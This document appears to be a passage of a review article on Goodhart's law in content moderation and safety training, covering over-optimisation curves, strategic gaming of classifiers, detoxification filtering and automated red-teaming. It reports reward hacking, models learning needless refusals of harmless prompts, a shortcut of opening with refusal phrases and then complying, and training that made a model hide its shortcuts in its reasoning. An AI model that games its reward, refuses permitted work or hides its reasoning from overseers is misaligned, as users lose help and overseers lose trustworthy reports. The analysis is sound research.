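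In the adversarial form, someone with different goals responds to the score. A spammer who notices which messages get through will send more of that kind. The platform can also create the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A video site that paid creators for a low average harm score could get many bland filler videos and the same number of harmful ones.

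*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post on the original version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that Goodhart doesn't seem to have meant the regressional effect. The first objection is partly right, because "adversarial" describes who is doing the optimising, while the other three labels describe what goes wrong. A spammer usually succeeds through one of those three. Still, the labels lead to different expectations, since regressional error shrinks the benefit of optimising a harm score and the other forms can turn that benefit into a loss.

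### Errors that add up over repeated tries

A low error rate per item can become a high one per user or per test. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless texts, and a chatbot writes 100 harmless texts. If the errors are independent, each text has a 0.98 chance of getting through, and the chance that all of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one flag is therefore about 87 percent. For an error rate p and n samples, the formula is

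chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a classifier has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each safe reply, the chance of at least one false flag passes one half after 35 samples. A safety test that fails a model on any prompt where at least one of 100 replies is flagged would fail a perfectly safe model on 87 percent of prompts, so this scoring method can badly overcount harm.

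The same formula applies to missed violations. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, the classifier missed 280 of 1,000 violating posts. If every rewording of a violating post had an independent 28 percent chance of being missed, a poster who tried five versions would have an 81 percent chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely independent, because it usually gives the same text the same score each time, and replies to one prompt share a subject and vocabulary. The table shows three ways the same 2 percent error rate could be spread over prompts that each have 100 harmless replies.

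| How the false positives are spread | Chance that a prompt gets at least one flag |
|---|---|
| Every reply has its own 2 percent chance | 87% |
| A tenth of prompts have a 20 percent rate, the rest have none | 10% |
| One prompt in 50 is always flagged, the rest never are | 2% |

Every row averages two flags per 100 replies, and only the clustering differs. When errors cluster on particular prompts, fewer prompts are affected and those prompts are affected more often, so 87 percent overstates the risk for a typical prompt. Recent work on repeated sampling accounts for this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), for instance, includes the correlation between repeated calls to the same checker in its model.

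Clustering of missed violations is good for most users but bad for a platform facing an optimiser. A poster who finds the kind of content where misses cluster can keep getting violations past the classifier without further luck, whereas random misses would require luck on every post.

Retrying until an answer passes also changes how reliably a pass indicates a safe answer. Suppose a checker accepts every safe answer and wrongly accepts 2 percent of unsafe ones. On an easy prompt, where 90 percent of a model's answers are safe, only about 0.2 percent of accepted answers are unsafe. On a hard prompt, where 1 percent are safe, 66 percent of accepted answers are unsafe. The checker's error rate is the same on both prompts, but the model produces many more unsafe answers on the hard one.

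Researchers have seen this effect in mathematics and programming. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck answers that had passed an automatic checker, and they found more wrong answers to problems that had taken more attempts. LLM judges doing the same task underestimated the errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models wrote programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests. Once the researchers penalised buggy programs, extra attempts soon brought smaller gains and then losses, because the models finished the easy tasks early and false passes were more likely on the hard ones. A moderation system that regenerates a chatbot's answer until the harm score is low enough has the same weakness.

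### The over-optimisation curve

The simplest automatic optimiser is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the best score. A made-up example shows how raising n can first reduce harm and then increase it. The classifier scores 999 replies in 1,000 exactly right, and their harm is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The remaining reply has a true harm of 0.9 but gets a score of 0.01.

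| Replies to choose from | Average harm score of the chosen reply | Its average true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

The score improves in every row. True harm is lowest at about 30 replies and then rises, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a misclassified reply, and the program always picks that reply if there is one. Measuring 99.9 percent accuracy on ordinary replies would not reveal this rise in harm.

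Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured such curves in 2022 for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions as a reward in training. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

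They plotted this true quality against the distance between the optimised model and the starting model. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, says how much more likely the optimised model is to produce its own outputs than the starting model was. It is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. A model that hasn't changed has a KL of 0. For best-of-n there is an exact formula with the natural logarithm:

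KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gain in true quality, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain. Their values depend on the proxy and the method. Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

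best-of-n: d = α / 2β

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1)

After true quality peaks, it falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, while reaching twice that distance would take about 200 billion. Because each further step needs many times more samples, there is a natural limit on how far best-of-n can go. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because every update starts from the model the last one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

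The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples and then found that it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, only made training settle earlier and did not improve quality at a given distance, though this result may depend on the training settings. Distance was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain.

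Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since regressional error alone would have slowed the rise in quality but not reversed it. They note that the gold model was itself a proxy for people, so the curves miss any gap between the labels and what people wanted. They also note that the experiment doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of a proxy, because the models were too weak for it. The rewards measured general preference, so applying the curves to a harm score is an inference based on a similar mechanism.

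### Later tests of the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. A developer therefore can't avoid over-optimisation just by leaving out the separate reward model.

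Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed best-of-n and related methods mathematically. They compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. Their theorem allows four patterns as optimisation increases: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the turning point after a rise the hacking threshold, and their algorithm for finding it needs some examples with known true quality. Their claim that there is at most one turning point seems too general, however. It holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but a classifier with several separate blind spots could produce more than one turn.

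Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the amount of training data moves the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. For M comparisons and a distance limit K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. While K is smaller, more optimisation still helps. Once K passes log M, the data can't support any further gain, and continuing to optimise risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting a hundred times more comparisons raises log M, and so the useful distance, by only about 4.6. With best-of-n, covering that extra distance takes roughly a hundred times more samples and improves quality only modestly.

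The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak quality when the labels were clean and about 95 percent when they were noisy. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the square root is less certain than the broader finding that returns diminish quickly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a model against the proxy.

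Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language-model judges to train models for creative writing. Judges of this kind now also grade content for harm. The judges learned from a larger gold judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the models trained with them reached a lower peak rating from the gold judge.

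In one run with a reasoning judge, the trained model's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end. A model trained with the same judge, but before the judge had received its special training, finished at 542. A checkpoint from partway through the judge's training, with 79.2 percent accuracy, also produced a better writer than the final version, with 82.3 percent. If harm judges behave the same way, a developer who chooses one by its benchmark accuracy could end up training a worse model.

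Two of their results seem at odds with those of 2022. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, so more movement gave better ratings within the tested range. Larger models trained by reasoning judges also peaked earlier, at about step 130 for the largest and step 320 for the next, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that model size hardly mattered. The results don't strictly conflict, because the later study measured progress in steps and Gao and colleagues measured it in distance from the starting model.

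The comparison between kinds of judge needs caution because the gold judge gave direct verdicts, like the judges that performed better, and all the models came from one family. A different judge preferred the supposedly better stories in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the highly rated stories opened with the same line, which suggests that the gold judge could itself be exploited.

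### People as optimisers

People who post online also respond to scores, but they lose something with each change. A seller who tones down a misleading advertisement may lose customers, and somebody who rewrites a threat may make it less frightening. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game with two moves. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change an item before Jury classifies it. Contestant makes the change only if it gains more from passing than it loses from the change, and Jury tries to choose a classifier that will still be accurate afterwards.

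Suppose that the policy forbids posts with a true harm above 0.5 and that the classifier scores every unaltered post correctly. Suppose also that an author gains 1 by getting a post through and loses 5 per unit of change in its score, so it is worth lowering the score by up to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, posts that start with scores as high as 0.7 can pass because their authors lower the score without reducing the harm.

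Jury can anticipate this and set the threshold at 0.3. A post then has to start at 0.5 or below to get through, so the classifier again stops everything that breaks the policy. But users whose acceptable posts start between 0.3 and 0.5 must now lower those scores to get through. Lowering a score from 0.4 to 0.3 uses up 0.5, half of what posting was worth to the user.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average cost to people who deserve to pass. If acceptable posts in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the social burden is as follows.

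| Threshold | Violating posts that still pass | Average cost per acceptable post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | those from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | those from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.20 |

The first step closes half the gap and imposes a quarter of the total burden. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that does better against gaming than the classifier that would be best if nobody gamed it also imposes a higher burden. They argue that the right threshold will often lie between the two extremes. On a real platform most acceptable posts score near zero, so the average burden would be much lower than in the table, and a small group of users would bear nearly all of it.

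That group is unlikely to be random. Milli and colleagues show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups and that the gap widens as the institution guards more strictly against gaming. Classifiers that give higher scores to harmless posts in African American English create this situation. If a dialect adds 0.1 to the score, an acceptable post that would have scored 0.25 scores 0.35 instead. With the threshold at 0.3, its author bears a burden of 0.25, while the author of an equivalent post in another dialect bears none.

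A stricter threshold also works only while gaming the score takes a lot of effort. Suppose an exploit reduces the effort needed per unit of score change from 5 to 1. With the effort they are willing to make, authors can then move a score by 1.0, the whole length of the scale, and no threshold will stop them. Lowering the threshold further would only penalise people who don't know the exploit.

A better defence is to rely on features that are hard to change without defeating the content's purpose. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malware, where the spammer can easily change the wording but needs to keep the link. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard each change would be for a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and their estimates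 were partly wrong. The spammers' responses came from the model, so the test supports the method but doesn't show how real spammers behave.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for "separable" costs, in which the cost of a change depends on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. For general costs, they proved that even coming close to the best classifier is computationally intractable, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that if costs are separable, then for any two versions of an item, changing at least one of them into the other must be free. That seems unrealistic for posts, where rewriting usually takes some effort in either direction.

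The theory also assumes that people posting content know the classifier and respond perfectly, which Milli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Keeping the classifier secret makes gaming harder, but Hardt and colleagues don't think it is a robust solution, since details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the classifier's decisions.

### When adapting improves the content

Some changes that people make in response to a classifier are what the platform wants. A user who takes the insults out of an angry reply lowers both its score and its harm. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) counts editing content to follow a platform's guidelines as beneficial and excludes it from the distortion that moderation is meant to reduce. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) cites research, including work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, on designing classifiers that encourage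 people to put effort into real improvement.

A classifier trained on labels relies both on features that make a post harmful and on features that merely tend to accompany harm. Removing the first kind makes the post less harmful, but removing the second only changes the score. People writing posts will tend to make whichever change is easier, and swapping a few words is usually easier than giving up the point of the message.

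A change can also lower the score of a harmless post. When a classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, someone could have lowered it by leaving out the word "gay". That edit would not have disguised any harm or improved the post, and readers would have lost a true and harmless statement. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* finds a related conflict in its model. The boundary that deters the most distortion tends to run through the region where most people's content lies, while protecting free speech pushes it out towards the edges.

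## Training and filtering language models against a harm score

Developers also shape text to suit a moderation classifier when they use its harm score to make a language model safer. They can search for low-scoring text much more thoroughly than a person rewording a post can.

### Three ways to lower the score

Training-set filtering removes documents with high harm scores before the language model is trained. Output filtering discards replies with high scores after the trained model generates several. Developers can also use the score to steer the model as it generates a reply, or reward low scores in reinforcement learning.

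KL, the measure of distance introduced earlier, gives a rough idea of how much optimisation each method applies. If a filter keeps a share s of the documents, each remaining document becomes 1/s times as likely, so

KL = −log s

Discarding half the training documents gives a KL divergence of 0.69 per document, and choosing the lowest-scoring of four replies gives 0.64 per reply. Both methods only select from text that already exists or that the model would have written anyway, so they can't move far from the original distribution without discarding nearly everything.

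Steering guides the language model toward a good reply during generation instead of relying on one to turn up by chance. In one version, called PPLM, a small classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activity. Before the model generates each token, the program makes several changes to that activity to lower the predicted toxicity.

Reinforcement learning can move the model furthest. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

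average reward − β × KL

β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is low, training can change the model a lot for a slightly better score.

### DeepMind's 2021 experiment

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, compared training-set filtering, output filtering and PPLM on a language model that continued whatever text it was given. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents.

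The researchers scored the documents with Perspective and trained three new models, each without the documents that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the collection, which gives KL divergences from the full collection of about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5. These thresholds are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for moderation. Only 0.6 percent of the documents scored 0.5 or more, so almost everything the filters removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless.

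For output filtering, the model generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. A separate classifier produced these scores, so that Perspective would score the final outputs without also having selected them. For the models with filtered training data, Perspective was used both to filter the data and to score the outputs.

The test used 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5.

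| Method | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Training data filtered at 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filtering | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| All three, with training data filtered at 0.05 | 0% | 1% | 8% |

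Output filtering lowered harm scores more than the strictest training-set filter did, with less than half the KL divergence. This is probably because output filtering acts directly on the text being graded, while the training-set filter mostly affected documents that were never toxic.

The continuations were only 20 tokens long, and cutting a text off at a fixed point can leave part of a word that looks like a swear word. The researchers repeated the test with passages of up to 100 tokens that ended at a full sentence. For non-toxic openings, the result was 37 percent for the standard model and 4 percent for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, so the cut-off didn't cause the improvement.

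### What human raters found

The researchers then collected human ratings of 300 samples per setting, at least three per sample. They counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and discarded the few "not sure" answers. High-scoring outputs had become so rare that random selection would have included hardly any, so they included more of them and weighted the averages to compensate.

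Human-rated toxicity also fell, and settings with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings. Perspective was therefore a partly valid proxy, and optimising against it did some good. In a separate test with tweets as openings, the average human rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English (AAE) and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in English associated with white users. Each average comes from only 100 samples, with standard errors of up to 0.04, so the sizes of the falls are uncertain.

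Perspective was much less reliable on the outputs that still scored high. People judged far fewer of the outputs scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the researchers applied stronger measures. After the strongest measures, most of the outputs Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives. A blurb for a course in double bass and bassoon scored 0.95, and a review of a lemony drink scored 0.89. Perspective was trained on comments from online discussions, which differ from fragments of machine-written advertising.

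When the researchers combined all three methods, only three of the rated samples fell in the top quarter of the scale, so the evidence is weakest where the effect should be largest. The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many disagreements arose because the instructions didn't specify whether satire, crime reporting or a quotation of somebody else's insult should count as toxic.

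Many of the outputs that still scored high contained identity terms, whose toxicity Perspective already tended to overrate. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 percent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered data, compared with 4.1 percent for the standard model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs as a rough check and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear.

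The share could rise from 4.1 to 30.2 percent without the filtered model writing more of these texts. Of 1,000 high-scoring outputs from the standard model, 41 would mention the word. If filtering didn't affect those 41 but reduced the other 959 by nine tenths, the share would rise to about 30 percent.

### What filtering cost the model

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A model's loss is higher when it gives less probability to the tokens that come next. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data had about the same loss as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On a test that requires following a long passage, the filtered model's accuracy was 34.9 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the standard model.

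Its loss rose by 34 percent on the most toxic documents, which a developer might welcome, and by 7 percent on the least toxic. The increases were uneven across groups:

- The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women.
- Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.
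- Tweets in AAE already had a higher loss than tweets in English associated with white users, at 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

The filter's own errors probably explain much of this. Perspective gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9 percent of the AAE tweets and 15.4 percent of the other tweets. Text in AAE made up only 0.07 percent of the training collection, so the model had few examples to learn from even before filtering.

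Output filtering caused only small and similar increases in loss for all the groups tested. But Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can't reveal this kind of harm reliably. Suppose an output filter almost never lets through texts that mention women, accepting each with a small probability ε. The filtered system is then at worst 1/ε times less likely to produce such a text than the original model. Loss is an average over the text's n tokens, so it rises by at most

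−(log ε) / n

If the filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about a subject, the per-token loss on a 500-token text about that subject rises by at most 0.04. A developer could therefore block nearly all text about a subject and see almost no change in the loss. A large increase in loss for one group is evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't show that the filter is fair.

### How precision can fall without gaming

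Precision falls when toxic text becomes rarer, even if the classifier works as well as before. This may partly explain the false positives in the 2021 experiment, which look like a classifier breaking down under optimisation. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 10,000 texts.

| | 10 percent toxic | 0.5 percent toxic |
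|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 180 | 199 |
| Precision | 83% | 18% |

The number of false positives barely changes, while the number of correct flags falls from 900 to 45. If b is the share of texts that are toxic, then

precision = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.02(1 − b))

Precision drops below one half once fewer than about 2.2 percent of texts are toxic. A developer who makes a model much less toxic should therefore expect most remaining flags to be wrong. Welbl and colleagues' finding fits this explanation well and by itself isn't evidence of reward hacking.

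Harmless text that scores high is also no use to an optimiser seeking low scores. If the optimiser had found an exploit, the harmful outputs would be among those with low scores.

### Evidence that would show exploitation

The share of toxic texts that the classifier misses is a better measure than precision because it doesn't depend on how common toxic text is. But it can also rise without any exploitation. Suppose an output filter discards every text flagged in the first column of the table. Of the 8,920 texts left, 100 are toxic, and the classifier misses all of them. The measured toxicity is now zero, which overstates the improvement. Real toxicity has still fallen from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, though, and the 100 missed texts were there before filtering.

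Exploitation would show up as an increase in harmful texts with low scores. If the original model wrote 100 such texts in every 10,000 and the optimised model wrote 300, optimisation would have pushed the model towards harmful texts that the classifier misses. To count these texts, people have to read many low-scoring outputs, nearly all of which are harmless.

About 105 of the 300 samples in each of Welbl and colleagues' settings came from the lowest quarter of the scale. Even if raters had found none of them toxic, the true rate of toxicity in that quarter could have been as high as 3 percent. The overall fall in human ratings makes it unlikely that exploitation cancelled out the benefit, but a small amount of exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

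The study's correlations between scores and human ratings are also ambiguous. For Perspective, the correlation fell from 0.49 with the standard model to 0.30 with the most heavily filtered training data, and to 0.17 when the researchers added output filtering. The drop could be a sign of exploitation, but removing the clearest cases also weakens a correlation. Adding PPLM as well brought it back to 0.49. The scores of the classifier that did the output filtering matched human ratings about as well afterwards (0.62) as before (0.59), so using it to choose among four replies doesn't seem to have made its scores less reliable.

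The uneven losses are better evidence of reward hacking in the 2021 experiment. Removing harmless text about gay people or in African American English lowers the average harm score without making anything safer. The scores probably improved partly for this reason and partly because toxicity really fell.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

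*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates failures caused by training from those the model already had. The test compares each of the trained model's answers with the starting model's answer to the same question and selects those that received a higher reward. A stronger judge then decides how many of the selected answers are failures. If 35 percent of them are failures, compared with 20 percent of all answers, training has been favouring failures. The test can be no more accurate than the judge, which in this study was another language model.

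### Rewards that teach needless refusal

A chatbot can get a perfect harm score by refusing to answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which this happened. The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model using their own moderation classifier as the only source of reward. A response earned 1 if the classifier judged both its written reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

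They also tried a hybrid reward, in which a second model scored how helpful each answer was. An unsafe answer could earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, so refusing was better than doing harm but usually worse than helping. They graded the results with WildGuard, a separate moderation classifier, and with a much larger language model as a judge, to avoid using the classifier from training. The table gives the model's results when it answered without reasoning first.

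| | Before training | Harm score only | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe according to the LLM judge | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |

The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Even if the refusal rate covers both kinds and the model refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 135 (64 percent) of the harmless ones.

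A refusal really is safe, so the model could learn to refuse without any mistake by the classifier. The reward left out helpfulness, as the cleaning robot's reward in the earlier example left out the kitchen. All the training prompts were harmful, so the model never lost anything by refusing. This is reward hacking if the goal is a useful and safe chatbot, but it doesn't exploit an error in the harm score.

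The change barely affected scores on general tests. The model's score on a mathematics test went from 19.1 to 19.5 percent, and its win rate in a comparison of general answers fell only from 9.5 to 8.5 percent. It evidently still answered ordinary questions and refused mainly when a prompt resembled the harmful ones from training. A developer who checked only safety and general ability could easily have missed the problem.

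Training with the hybrid reward does not appear to have found weaknesses that moderation classifiers share, even though WildGuard rated the trained model considerably safer than the LLM judge did. The share of all answers that the judge rated unsafe but WildGuard passed fell from at least 17.2 percent before training to at most 13.5 percent after, since the judge then rated only 13.5 percent of answers unsafe. When the model reasoned before answering, the share was at least 15.2 percent before training and between 14.0 and 16.6 percent after, so it is unclear whether it fell. No human ratings are available to settle whether the judge or WildGuard was right.

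Yao and colleagues studied refusal in models that answer questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of an answer and strongly favoured refusals. Because this reward was a set of rules rather than a learned classifier, the experiment shows the effect of rewarding refusal but provides little evidence about blind spots in a harm score. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the judge classified 42.6 percent of answers as reward hacking after training, and 48.1 percent when the questions were ambiguous. The rate was even higher among newly rewarded answers, so training had created failures, not just preserved old ones.

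Larger models did better, but at 32 billion parameters the hacking rate was still 18.3 percent, and the judge rated 54.9 percent of answers worse than those from before training. A reward that also compared each answer with a reference answer cut the hacking rate to 11.9 percent. Adding points for mentioning what was in the image raised it to 14.1 percent, because the reward checked for keywords and a model could name objects without using the image properly.

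Several recent methods reduce needless refusals by using rewards that a model can lose by refusing. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and counts ambiguous prompts as harmless. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards a model for recognising when a dangerous-looking prompt is harmless and then answering it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for exploring harmful lines of thought in its reasoning, as long as the final answer is safe. It reports fewer refusals of ambiguous prompts with no loss of safety. This approach would be impossible under the Qwen3Guard reward, which gave nothing to an answer whose reasoning looked unsafe.

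### Sounding safe

A model could also learn to sound safe while giving a harmful answer. The LLM judges that preferred answers with an added apology would reward this. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a similar "refusal-cue shortcut" in specialised safety classifiers. A model trained against such a classifier could earn a low harm score by opening with refusal phrases and then complying.

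There is less evidence that training produces this behaviour than that it produces needless refusal. In the Qwen3Guard experiment, the LLM judge rated as safe 99.7 percent of the answers from the model trained on the harm score alone. This suggests that the refusals were genuine, unless the judge relied on the same shortcut.

Training pressure can change what a model reveals about its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During that run, the model came to discuss its shortcuts less openly, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose.

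## When harmless text is scored as harmful

An optimiser can exploit a classifier's false positives as well as its misses. This happens mainly in automated safety testing, or red-teaming, where a program searches for prompts that make a chatbot produce something harmful and a classifier labels each response as harmful or harmless.

In a common version, one language model writes test prompts, the chatbot answers them, and the classifier scores the result. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write prompts that lead to high harm scores. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists OpenAI's Moderation API, Llama Guard and Perspective as possible classifiers, and *Active Attacks* (2025) uses a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. A penalty usually keeps the prompts close to ordinary language.

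The search earns the same reward whether the chatbot wrote something harmful or the classifier misjudged a harmless reply. This matters more for safer chatbots, because when harmful replies are rarer, a larger share of the classifier's flags are false. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches it but also flags 2 percent of the rest, about 20 of the 21 flags are false, and the search learns almost entirely from the classifier's mistakes. It may never return to the one real failure the testers needed to know about.

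### A search that settled on refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, describe a search for attack prompts that went wrong because a classifier gave harmless replies high scores. For chatbots with safety training, they normally used Llama Guard's scores as the reward. In a side experiment on Meta's Llama 2 7B, they switched to a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and the search settled on prompts that the chatbot refused. The paper prints four of these refusals, which scored between 0.72 and 0.96 on the hate-speech classifier and between 0.00 and 0.02 on Llama Guard.

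The classifier scored each prompt together with its reply, which may explain the result. Three of the four prompts asked for ways to hurt an invented group of people, and the refusals repeated parts of the request. Violent words therefore appeared in both the prompt and the reply, and the experiment can't show which raised the score. The reward also favoured natural-sounding prompts, which should keep a search away from strange strings that fool a classifier, but this didn't help here because the prompts were fluent English. Two other search methods had the same problem with this classifier, so the problem probably came from the classifier.

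Four examples don't show how often this happened, and the comparison scores came from another classifier, not from people. Each reply begins by declining the request, so few readers would dispute Llama Guard's classification of these four. Its classifications elsewhere in the paper are more doubtful. In a search that used Llama Guard's score as the reward, one success, with a score of 0.85, was a reply about the benefits of making "fake jackets" for Australian shops that sell alcohol. The request barely makes sense, and the search may just have found words that Llama Guard associates with crime.

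Another result in the paper suggests that the replies did affect Llama Guard's scores. One search produced a set of almost identical prompts that succeeded 98 percent of the time on the chatbot used in training but never succeeded on nine of ten other chatbots. The prompts were the same for every chatbot, so the difference in scores must have come from the replies.

### What the judge gets to read

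The text that a judge reads alongside a reply can greatly affect its verdict. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a review of research on prompt security. They used the judge from the HarmBench safety benchmark, which reads a description of the requested behaviour and then the reply. The judge graded each of 397 saved replies from one model twice, once with the original harmful request as the description and once with the rewritten prompt that the model had received. Another judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the replies without seeing any request.

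The table shows the share of replies that each judge called harmful. The rows differ in which language model helped to write the prompts.

| Model that helped write the prompts | HarmBench, with rewritten prompt | HarmBench, with original request | GPT-4.1 mini, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 6% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 3% | 27% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89% | 18% | 61% |

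The choice of description changed the HarmBench judge's result by 71 to 87 percentage points on identical replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that harmful wording in a rewritten prompt may influence the judge, and that a judge given the original request may miss a reply to a disguised version of it. Without human labels, we can't tell which column is most accurate. But if a judge reads the prompt, a search can raise its measured success by writing more alarming prompts, even if the replies stay the same.

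The choice of judge can also decide whether a defence appears to work. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that adds a tuned safety instruction to the prompt. The measured rate of harmful replies rose 3.2 points with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, fell 2.0 points with a simple check for refusal phrases, and showed no clear change with the HarmBench judge.

### An audit with human labels

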